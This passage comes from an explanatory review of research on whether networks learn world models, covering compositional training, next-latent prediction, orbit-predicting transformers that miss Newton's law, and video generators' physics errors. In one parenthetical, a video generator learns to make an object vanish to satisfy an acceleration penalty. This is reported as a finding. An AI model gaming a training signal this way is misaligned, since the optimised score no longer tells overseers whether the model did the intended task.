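Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller network through training on random walks. It learned which turns were legal before it could reliably distinguish individual junctions. It seems to have first grouped junctions by their legal turns, then separated them within each group. A network early in training can therefore appear to merge states, as with the boards in Othello, even if it later learns to distinguish them.

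### The same paths with a different question

The Manhattan and Othello comparisons changed the data, but Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, kept the data fixed and changed what the network had to predict from it.

Their artificial worlds have 1,024 numbered states and a few actions. From any state, each action leads to a particular state. In one world, action L shuffles the states at random, and the constraint is that action R reverses L. If L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from 1 to 2. The researchers trained networks on 95 per cent of the transitions and withheld 5 per cent, chosen so that each could be worked out from the training transitions and the world's constraint. States with nearby numbers are no more likely to be connected than any others, so a network that has not learned the constraint can only guess, with about one chance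 in a thousand of being right.

The shortest description of this world includes the constraint. Naming one of 1,024 states takes 10 bits, so storing all the training transitions separately takes about 19,500 bits. Storing where L leads from each state takes 10,240 bits, plus a short clause saying that R reverses L. A learner that minimised description length would therefore predict the withheld transitions correctly.

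The usual method is *next-state training*. Suppose a training path starts at state 7, L leads from 7 to 3, and R leads from 3 back to 7. The network learns to predict 3 from "7, L", then 7 from "7, L, 3, R". Transformers trained this way learned every training transition but got only 0.4 per cent of the withheld ones right, no better than chance. Making the network and the world larger and training for longer did not help, though even the largest network had only about 10 million parameters.

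In *compositional training*, the network gets the same paths, but the second question leaves out the 3, so it has to predict 7 from "7, L, R". Transformers trained this way got at least 93 per cent of the withheld transitions right. Detkov and Thomson also tried worlds in which the order of two actions makes no difference, and worlds in which one action has the same effect as two others in succession. Compositional training averaged 96 per cent across these three kinds of constraint and across transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, while next-state training stayed at chance in all of them.

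The likely reason is that when the intermediate state is visible, the latest state and action determine every answer, so a lookup table of single transitions is perfect. When it is hidden, the network has to compute the result of L in a form to which it can apply R, unless it memorizes a table of two-step answers, which would also fit the training paths. Hiding the state therefore doesn't force the network to learn the constraint, but it makes single transitions part of a larger calculation, and in practice that was enough for the network to learn it.

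The rule that networks learn what their data determine is therefore incomplete, because the kind of training also matters. Here the data determined every withheld transition, and both kinds of training fitted the visible ones perfectly, but only one kind produced a network that could infer the withheld ones. As in modular addition, this ability came late. Transformers in the L and R world had learned all the training transitions by step 1,200 but did not reach 50 per cent on the withheld ones until about step 16,000.

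Coverage still mattered with the better question. In the world where one action equals two others in succession, the researchers varied how many examples of the combined action the network was trained on. With 922 examples, it got 93 per cent of the withheld ones right. That fell to 62 per cent with 512 examples, 24 per cent with 256, and 2 per cent with 31.

### A false rule and a missing one

In 64 per cent of its errors after next-state training, the network gave the state that a *different* action leads to from the same starting point, as if the two actions were identical. The training transitions contradicted this at almost every state. The network seems to have associated each state with its neighbours and used those neighbours when it had no stored answer. This heuristic works only in a world where the actions really are identical. Detkov and Thomson built such a world, and it was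 the only one in which next-state training succeeded. Treating different actions as identical also accounted for 36 per cent of the errors after compositional training.

Models trained either way could not learn periodicity, the constraint that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. They failed even when trained on paths of up to eight actions, which are long enough to show it. Networks do learn modular addition, which also involves a cycle, but that cycle is a single circle joining all the numbers, while the states in the periodic worlds fall into hundreds of separate small loops.

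Accuracy also falls when the inverse rule holds only in part. Detkov and Thomson built family trees in which "parent" and "child" are exact inverses as long as everyone has one child. With compositional training, accuracy on the withheld relations was then 99 per cent. It fell to 63 per cent when each parent had a 10 per cent chance of a second child, and to 13 per cent when that chance was 50 per cent. In trees with second children, the parent of a person's child is still that person, but the child of a person's parent may be a sibling.

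### Rooms and families

Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison in AI2-THOR, a virtual 3D environment where an agent can step left, right, forward and back. A step left undoes a step right, and forward then right leads to the same spot as right then forward, unless an object is in the way. The network had to predict what the agent would see next. When the intermediate view was visible during training, the network correctly predicted 50 per cent of the withheld steps that depended on undoing a step and 51 per cent of those that depended on changing the order. Shifting the pixels of the current view scored 41 and 44 per cent, so the network had learned little geometry. When the intermediate view was hidden during training, the network's scores rose to 83 and 93 per cent.

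To test language models, the researchers hid a state by leaving out a person's name. They took family relations and lines of succession from Wikidata, renamed the people, and trained existing models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters on sentences about them. One version of the sentences named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other did not ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The models then had to complete facts that the training sentences never stated directly, such as who Dana's grandparent is. Models trained with the middle name included were right about 1 per cent of the time. Those trained without it were right 73 per cent of the time about grandparents and 45 per cent about predecessors and successors. With either version, the models failed to infer who someone's child is from a sentence about that person's parent, as expected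 from the result on branching trees.

The grandparent result is weaker than it looks, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly gives the answer. Detkov and Thomson tested how much this helps in one of their artificial worlds by removing every path from the start of a withheld transition to its end. The score after compositional training fell from 92 to 50 per cent, so these paths explain much of the success but not all of it. Next-state training scored zero with or without them.

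### Inferences that depend on other inferences

All the withheld transitions so far follow directly from ones the network has seen. Others take several rounds of inference. Suppose that actions F and R give the same result in either order. F leads from state 1 to state 0, and R leads from 0 to 2, so F then R leads from 1 to 2. R then F must also lead from 1 to 2, so if R leads from 1 to 3, F must lead from 3 to 2. Inferring this takes one round, or two if the step from 1 to 3 is also missing from the training data and has to be inferred first.

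After compositional training on two-action paths, the networks got 95 per cent of one-round transitions right, 49 per cent of two-round ones, 15 per cent of three-round ones and 5 per cent of four-round ones. Beyond four rounds, they did no better than chance. Lengthening the training paths to three actions raised the two-round score to about 92 per cent, and lengthening them to four raised it to 95 per cent. The score for the deepest inferences then levelled off at around 20 per cent instead of falling to chance.

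The networks also learned the transitions in this order. With four-action paths, they reached half their final score on one-round transitions after 26,000 training steps, on two-round transitions after 50,000 and on three-round transitions after 102,000. A network got a transition right without also having learned the withheld ones it depends on in only 3 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the researchers shuffled the dependencies. This suggests that training is something like deriving the consequences one round at a time, slowly and with errors that accumulate.

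### Training a network to predict further ahead

The Manhattan taxi directions already leave out the intermediate junctions, so there are none left to remove from the training data. But the network only has to predict the next turn, not the place it leads to. Two other changes to training address this.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small second network during training. It takes the next token and the transformer's final activations at the current position, and predicts the final activations at the following position. The two networks learn together, which pushes the transformer to produce activations that the second network can update one token at a time.

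If this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, the activations at each position must contain everything in the past that matters for the future. The activations give the probabilities of the next token. Given that token, the second network predicts the next activations, which give the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end, without using the earlier tokens again. In Othello, such a network could not fail to represent the difference between two boards merely because they allow the same next moves, though a network with only ordinary training might.

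Teoh and colleagues tested next-latent prediction on the Manhattan random walks. Every network they trained predicted a legal next turn 100 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the compression score was 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes still succeeded when detours replaced 75 per cent of the turns. Both figures are better than Vafa and colleagues reported, apparently because the networks went through the data six times instead of once. Next-latent prediction raised them to 0.71 and 95 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues also compared the two methods, in smaller networks. Next-latent prediction raised the share of streets their probes could recover from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, but success with the most difficult detours hardly changed, rising from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

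The small second network can be useful by itself. Teoh and colleagues trained models to track successive rearrangements of five objects, using sequences of 12 steps, and tested them on sequences of 36. The two-layer transformer failed on the longer sequences, but the second network, which applies the same update at every step, stayed above 95 per cent accuracy. The benefits for ordinary text were slight. A 1.3-billion-parameter language model averaged 59.2 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8 per cent after ordinary training.

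*Multi-token prediction*, a simpler change, has the network predict several future tokens at once. In Teoh and colleagues' experiment, it matched next-latent prediction on detours, at 95 per cent, but left compression at 0.64. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, explain that routes that share a future give the network similar targets, so it learns to represent them alike. This can help, but the network may then treat the routes as more alike than they are. In a very small model trained on the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, predicting two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which appeared in neither route, because D leads to E just as C does. In larger networks, the probability of such illegal jumps rose with the number of steps predicted, though it remained tiny.

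Zhong and colleagues reduce this effect by also training the network to match its predicted activations to those it produces when it follows the actual route, an idea close to next-latent prediction. When trained in the ordinary way on the shortest routes through Manhattan, the network scored 0.108 on compression and completed 69.2 per cent of routes when detours replaced 1 per cent of turns. Training it to predict eight turns ahead with their correction raised these figures to 0.143 and 73.3 per cent, but reduced distinction precision somewhat. In Vafa and colleagues' study, ordinary training on random walks had scored 0.50 and 99 per cent, so the new objective recovered only a small part of what the network had lost by training only on shortest routes.

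## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

Two different descriptions of a single planet's orbit both give the right positions. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a force that pulls the planet towards the Sun. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned the ellipse, the force or neither. "If you only care about orbits, Newton didn't add much," Vafa (2025) wrote in a thread on X, but Newton's laws also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets.

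### An ellipse or a force

Around a given star, four numbers fix a planet's motion in a plane. In Kepler's description they are the size of the ellipse, its eccentricity (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a long thin ellipse), the direction in which it points, and the planet's place on it at some moment. Kepler's equation then gives the position at any other time in one go:

nt = E − e sin E

Here t is the time since the planet was closest to the star, n is 2π divided by the length of its year, e is the eccentricity, and E is an angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse.

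Newton's description also starts from four numbers, two for the planet's position and two for its velocity. It adds a rule for acceleration:

d²r/dt² = −GM r / |r|³

where r is the position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The pull weakens with the square of the distance, because one of the three powers in the denominator only cancels the length of r. To predict, one computes the acceleration, moves the planet ahead by a short time Δt, and repeats:

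r(next) ≈ 2 r(now) − r(before) + Δt² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where GM is 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it by 1 towards the star, which moves it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 inwards, to (0.980, 0.199). That matches the true position to three decimal places.

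Both descriptions take four numbers per orbit and a short program, so if the data contain only single planets around single stars, a preference for compression gives little reason to choose between them.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star and one to ten planets, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The network received the positions of all the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering −50 to 50 astronomical units. (One unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.)

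The network's predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would account for about 99.8 per cent of the variation within an orbit. The network's mean squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this simple predictor's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

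The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law by *fine-tuning* it to output the force on a planet. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new and usually smaller task. If the network already computed something like forces, it should need only a few examples. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

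They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each, and applied *symbolic regression* to the results. In this method, a program searches through short formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. It could combine the two masses and the distance by addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The researchers ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, including these two:

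F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The cosine formula doesn't contain the distance at all, and the sine formula makes the force rise and fall repeatedly as the distance grows.

The comparison was a simple learner that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and based each answer on the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples of its predictions. This learner is close to a lookup table, so its success shows that the training forces were sufficient for the task, given the right variables, but not that it had learned a law.

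Vafa and colleagues also tried three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun at the origin and gave the strength of the force at ten of them. They labelled the force values "outcomes" and did not mention forces. The models had to fill in the other 440 values.

In the researchers' printed example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is 728.3 at that position and 656.5 at the last one, (−20.28, −15.66). The inverse-square law therefore gives 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, for the last outcome. This law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text, but most of their answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law from them. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to recognise the problem as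 well as solve it.

### What the failed transfer shows

A planet's own mass cancels out of its equation of motion, which complicates the force test. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path, but the force on the heavy one is greater, so the positions contain very little information about the planet's mass, which is part of the force formula. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which visibly move each other. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which weakens with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong, so missing information about mass can't fully explain the failure.

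The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that they followed five other laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search may pick a different poorly fitting formula each time because the sample has changed slightly.

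The program that produced the training orbits solved Kepler's equation. Newton's law is true of these orbits, but a world model of the data could equally consist of ellipses. A network with a perfect model of the ellipses would still have to learn from the new examples how force depends on distance. If it failed to learn this, that would show only that it had no readily usable forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that the researcher specifies in advance.

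Later experiments suggest that success in fine-tuning depends on details of the original training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar transformers on 100,000 systems with one planet each, then fine-tuned them with 25 true forces per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The plain network averaged 0.34. A version that predicted changes in the planet's position relative to its star scored 0.37. When this version was also trained to predict how its own activations for the planet would change from one moment to the next, it scored 0.54. None of these three networks had any force labels before fine-tuning.

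How accurately a network predicted orbits was a poor guide to its force score. Adding a component that compares bodies in pairs cut the relative-position network's squared error on future positions by about two-thirds, but its force score fell from 0.37 to 0.25. The force scores come from a single training run of each network, so the ranking could change if the runs were repeated.

Christou and colleagues also trained a network on true forces alongside positions from the beginning. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 0.28, below the plain network. This could mean that fine-tuning misses knowledge a network already has, or that the force labels had taught the network little. On one selected orbit, some of the force-trained networks predicted the force's direction no better than if they had given their own average force at every point.

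### Tokens, noise and the length of the context

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Vafa and colleagues' network had not learned Newton's law, and how to change that. It begins with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which positions are close together, and without distances it cannot compute an inverse-square force.

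They took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and fitted the best linear map from each bin's list of numbers to its coordinate. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, which leaves a typical error of about 11 astronomical units over all the bins, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When they used the map to read back the positions on a circular orbit, they got a fuzzy cloud.

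In a simpler experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The quality of the network's map followed a clear pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The map improves with more data and worsens with more bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped less at the largest dataset sizes. Using fewer bins helped much more, although very wide bins make the predictions coarse.

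Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" for world models, which is probably too strong. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions to within a tiny fraction of 11 astronomical units, so it must have had usable information about position in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored non-linearly. They found that the map is hard to read from the first layer, which may also make it hard for later layers to use.

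An alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors accumulate. When a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so a small mistake can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit the error by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

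To address this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the target exact, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates predicted better than the best token-based ones at every training set size. Without noise, the continuous-coordinate networks could do worse when the training set was large, which would explain the earlier result.

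This gave accurate predictions but still no precise forces. Liu and colleagues then trained networks with context lengths between 2 and 100, where the context length is the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's rule needs only the last two. They used linear probes to look for the quantities in Kepler's and Newton's descriptions. The Kepler quantities were the long and short half-widths of the ellipse and a vector that gives its direction and eccentricity. The Newton quantities were the strength of the force and its two components.

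| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |

### Why the ellipse gave better predictions

The network that saw 100 positions could have computed the force just as precisely, because those positions included the latest two. Trained on prediction, it learned to fit an ellipse instead, and it predicted better than the network that computed the force. Anyone who chose between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have picked Kepler's description over Newton's.

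Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. The formula for the next position doubles any error in the current position and adds the error in the previous one. If both positions have errors of 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, the predicted position is typically off by about 0.22 in each coordinate. That is more than five times the 0.04 by which gravity moved the planet in the earlier example. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

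The spacing of the observations may also have mattered. Newton's rule is accurate only over short steps, while Kepler's equation works for any length of time. The smallest and most eccentric orbits in Liu and colleagues' data bring the planet to within 0.1 of the star, where the acceleration is 100. With a step of 0.2, the formula above would move the planet inwards by 4 units, four times the length of the orbit. A network that is given only two positions needs something more elaborate than this formula to predict such orbits well.

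In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the work, Liu argues that world models "are not unique". People can catch a ball, for example, by extrapolating its curve without solving any equations. He concludes that Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned Kepler's model. That is plausible but untested, because he and his co-authors searched for ellipses only in their own networks, which had continuous coordinates. They examined Vafa and colleagues' network only for its map of positions.

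### What the probe readings show

The probes found both descriptions in both networks to some extent. Even the weaker results explained about 90 per cent of the variation, so the networks differ mainly in how precisely the probes could recover each description. The force probes failed to explain about 0.1 per cent of the variation in the network with two positions, and roughly 10 per cent in the network with 100. Each figure comes from the layer where the probe did best.

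An R² of 0.999 for the force is less impressive than it sounds, because GM is 1 in all of Liu and colleagues' data, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A linear probe cannot compute an inverse square by itself, but it can often approximate one by combining many non-linear activations, whatever the network uses them for. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the probe's accuracy is possible without training the network. Researchers made that comparison with Othello-GPT, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

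They did not intervene on the activations either. One could alter the activations until the probe reads a stronger pull, then check whether the predicted position moves towards the star by the right amount. Without that test, we can't tell whether the model uses the force that the probe reads. Brodjian and colleagues found that some of their networks did not use readable information.

The probes gave a very different result for token-based networks. Christou and colleagues trained linear probes to predict acceleration from four of their networks, without changing the networks, and the probes' squared error was about 99 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. Star masses varied in those data, which makes the size of the acceleration harder to infer, but its direction is always towards the star. The average cosine between the predicted and true directions was still only about 0.2.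 These networks predicted orbits fairly well, though linear probes found no precise force in them.

The short context also produced precise forces in a world where every star has the same mass. When masses vary, a network has to infer how strongly each star pulls, which takes at least three positions of the planet, because two give its velocity but not its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues' stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun, so a network limited to two observations could not have predicted their orbits accurately.

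### Changes that would separate the two descriptions

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network has to learn mechanisms such as forces before it can generalise far beyond its training data, but they did not test this. The table compares two ideal predictors, one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions and one that computes the force from the last two. Both were trained on single planets orbiting identical stars.

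| Change | Fitting an ellipse | Computing the force |
|---|---|---|
| New orbit, same star | correct | correct |
| Star twice as heavy | right path, wrong timing | only half the true force |
| Sudden push to the planet | wrong while old positions remain in the context | correct once both positions come from after the push |
| Heavy second planet | wrong, because the path is no longer an ellipse | correct after someone adds the second pull |
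| Pull weakens with the cube of the distance | wrong, because the path is generally not an ellipse | correct after someone changes the formula for the pull |

Predicting from the force is not always better than fitting an ellipse. With a heavier star, the ellipse predictor still gets the path right, and it can correct the timing if it calculates the planet's speed from past positions. Using the force has a clear advantage after a sudden push, and researchers could test this on Liu and colleagues' existing networks without changing the inputs.

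A heavy second planet is the most important case in practice. With Newton's law, astronomers can account for it by adding a term for its pull. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they used this method to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. A network can add such a term only if it has an input for the second planet and has learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues' two-position network meets neither condition. At most, it has learned the force at each point around one star.

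Liu recommends training on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws cover both planetary orbits and chaotic motion, while ellipses describe only the orbits. He also suggests restricting only some parts of the network to recent inputs, rather than strictly limiting context, since tasks such as generating video need a longer memory.

Christou and colleagues trained their networks on systems with a single planet, then tested them with a second planet that exerted no pull. This should have been easy, because the original planet's true path stayed the same. The plain network's mean squared error for that planet rose from 5.5 to about 197 square astronomical units. For the network that used positions relative to the star, the error rose from 0.7 to 5.0, about the same as the error from assuming that the planet stands still.

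An ellipse fitted to the original planet's positions would have stayed the same, and so would the force from its star. The networks' predictions evidently depended on the layout of the training sequences, which each contained only one planet. Vafa and colleagues trained their network on systems with up to ten planets, so it might not have this weakness.

Running the network separately on the star and each planet left its predictions for the original planet unchanged. This works because the researchers built in the fact that the planets do not affect each other, and the method would give wrong answers for planets that do. Neither Christou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues simulated planets that attract one another, or orbits under a different force law, so it is still a conjecture that a network that computes forces would do better in those cases.

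## Video generators and the motion of simple objects

Unlike the networks that predicted orbits, which received coordinates, a video generator receives only pixels and must infer from them where an object is and how fast it is moving. OpenAI suggested in its report on the Sora video model that scaling up such generators could turn them into simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this idea on very simple scenes, some of which can be predicted with a line of arithmetic.

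### Balls with known speeds

The researchers trained *diffusion models*, which generate a video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. They trained each model from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew exactly which motions its training data contained. The videos showed three scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways that falls under gravity. Each video had 32 frames. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

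In the training videos, the balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and starting speeds between 1 and 4, in a world 10 units wide. The out-of-range tests used smaller or larger balls, speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, or both. A program located the balls in the generated frames and calculated the average error in their speeds. Even a perfect video of constant motion has an error of about 0.010, because the program measures positions from pixels.

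Within the training range, increasing model size and data together reduced error. For constant motion, a model with 22.5 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022. With 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, the error was 0.012, almost the minimum. But outside the range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better. The pattern was the same in the other two scenes.

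This is an awkward result for the argument from compression. The true rule for constant motion is to repeat the last step:

x(next) = 2 x(now) − x(before)

Without gravity, the orbit formula reduces to motion at constant velocity. This rule fits every training video and works at any speed, and it is hard to think of a shorter law, but the models still did not learn it. Perhaps, like the short program for Othello, the rule is hard to express in this kind of network, which removes noise from all the frames at once.

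### New combinations of familiar objects

For the third condition, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which objects fall, collide and knock each other over. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as a jar, a bar or a standing stick. Of the 70 possible combinations of four types, they kept 10 for testing and trained models on up to 60 others, with 100,000 videos of each.

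Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics. The researchers could not measure speed errors here, because their program was unreliable at locating irregular objects of similar colours.

| Combinations in training | Parameters | Judged implausible, familiar combinations | Judged implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
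| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set already included every pair of object types. A model that had learned how each pair interacts, and could apply this to scenes with more objects, should have done much better than 67 per cent. Results improved with a larger model and training on more of the combinations themselves. The judges went by first impressions, so a video could pass even if it differed from the correct outcome.

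### Imitating the nearest example

A simpler experiment shows what the models do when a speed is missing from their training data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between. If the first three frames of a test show a ball with a speed of 2.5, and the frames are 0.1 units of time apart, the ball should keep moving 0.25 units per frame. The model tended instead to make such balls speed up or slow down towards the speeds it had seen in training, even though the input frames showed the correct speed.

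When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Adding a few speeds from the middle of the gap also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed at 200,000.

In another trial, the researchers trained two models on fast balls and tested them on slow ones. The first was trained only on balls moving from left to right, and it made the slow balls move too fast. The second was also trained on mirror images of the same videos, and it sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the third frame. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. However, "closest" can't refer to velocity alone, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is nearer in velocity to the slowest rightward training ball, at 2.5, than to any ball moving left.

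To find out which features decide the match, the researchers set pairs of features against each other. In one trial, all the training videos showed red balls or blue squares, while the test videos began with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour but changed the shape after the opening frames, so blue balls became blue squares and red squares became red balls.

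When the training videos contained small red balls and large blue ones, the model again kept the colour and changed the size, in all 202 tests. After training on slow red balls and fast blue balls, it made slow blue balls speed up. The full order of precedence was colour, size, speed, shape, with size only slightly ahead of speed. In a control experiment with only red balls, the predictions stayed accurate, so the changes came from the conflict between features.

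The order seems to follow the number of pixels that would have to change. Recolouring a ball changes nearly all its pixels, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball by many more pixels. The order was then no longer fixed, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. This supports the explanation and means that the order isn't a general ranking of which attributes video models preserve.

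### More variety and more of the same

More videos from the same range made the models more accurate within that range but not outside it. Training on more combinations steadily improved their results on new combinations. The experiment with falling objects doesn't quite show that variety, rather than the number of videos, caused this improvement, because each added combination also added 100,000 videos. The missing-speed experiment is better evidence that variety matters, because spreading the same number of videos more evenly over the range was enough to improve the predictions.

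When training examples are close together, imitating them can look a lot like understanding. The training data for the collision scene left out square patches of the range of starting speeds for the two balls. The models did well on the missing patches that had training examples on all sides, and badly on those at the edge of the range. More varied training data therefore enlarges the region in which a model is accurate, but a model can be accurate there without having learned the law that governs the collision.

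### Repeating the test on larger generators

These models were small and trained only on simple shapes. Kang and colleagues also tested Stable Video Diffusion, a generator trained on ordinary video, which includes many more kinds of motion. Even after further training on balls moving at constant speed, it did worse than their own medium-sized model both within the training range, where its error was 0.051, and outside it, where its error was 0.908.

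Two later studies used Open-Sora 1.2, an open video generator from 2024. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained it further on 5,000 simulated videos of falling objects. It then predicted falls more accurately than several commercial generators, including Sora. It also did better than a copy without the earlier training on ordinary video, so that training had helped. The researchers then tested it on drops from up to 2.5 metres instead of 1.5, and up to 5 metres from the camera instead of 3. The average error in landing time roughly doubled, from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds. A fall from 2.5 metres takes about 0.71 seconds.

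Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained the same generator on 50,000 videos of falls, throws and slides down or up a ramp. Its speed error was 0.279 on familiar ranges and 0.423 on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps. They then added a training signal that penalises changes in acceleration, which should be constant in all these motions. This reduced the errors to 0.263 and 0.382. So even with part of Newton's law built into its training, the generator did worse outside the range than the plain version had done inside it. (The penalty needed a second signal to keep the object's appearance stable. Without it, the generator learned to make the object vanish, since an object that isn't there has no acceleration.)

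The gap between familiar and unfamiliar ranges is much smaller in these two studies than in Kang and colleagues' experiments, partly because the errors within the familiar range were already large. Faster throws also produce larger errors even if the relative accuracy stays the same. Where researchers have repeated the 2024 test, accuracy is still lower outside the range of the simulated training videos. But Open-Sora 1.2 is an old system, and no one has yet repeated the test on a leading 2026 generator with a known range of motion left out of its training data.

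### Current generators on tracks and ramps

In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the motion that newer systems generate follows any consistent law. They gave nine video generators, including Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0, a picture of a ball on a track or above a set of sloping paddles. They then tracked the ball through more than 5,000 generated videos and compared its path with a simulation.

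A ball released from rest cannot roll over a barrier higher than its starting point, because it doesn't have the energy. In the generated videos, balls crossed 43 of 49 such barriers, although the prompt said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity. The balls sped up and slowed down with the track's dips and rises, but in eight of the nine generators they were fastest before the bottom of a dip, when a real ball would still be speeding up. Li, Wu and colleagues found that a short memory of the recent slope describes this motion better than energy conservation does. The generators would then be using a heuristic about nearby shapes, which works on gentle tracks and fails at a high barrier.

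The bounces were no more consistent. The researchers used each generator's single bounces to estimate how bouncy and slippery the paddles were, then predicted its bounces in scenes with three paddles from these estimates. The estimates improved the predictions for only one of the six generators with enough usable bounces.

Some errors arise even when every motion is within the training range. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on five balls bouncing in a box. Models that generated all the frames together got worse as the videos and their chains of collisions grew longer, while models that generated the frames in order stayed almost equally accurate. With a single ball, the two methods did equally well at every length. Each collision depends on the ones before it, which causes the same difficulty as updating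 an Othello board in a fixed number of layers. A ball moving at constant speed has no such chain of collisions, so this difficulty can't explain the failure on new speeds.

### What physics benchmarks measure

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known physics benchmark. It has 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the start of a video and must produce the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and in the real recording. The difference between the two takes of each experiment sets the highest score one could expect.

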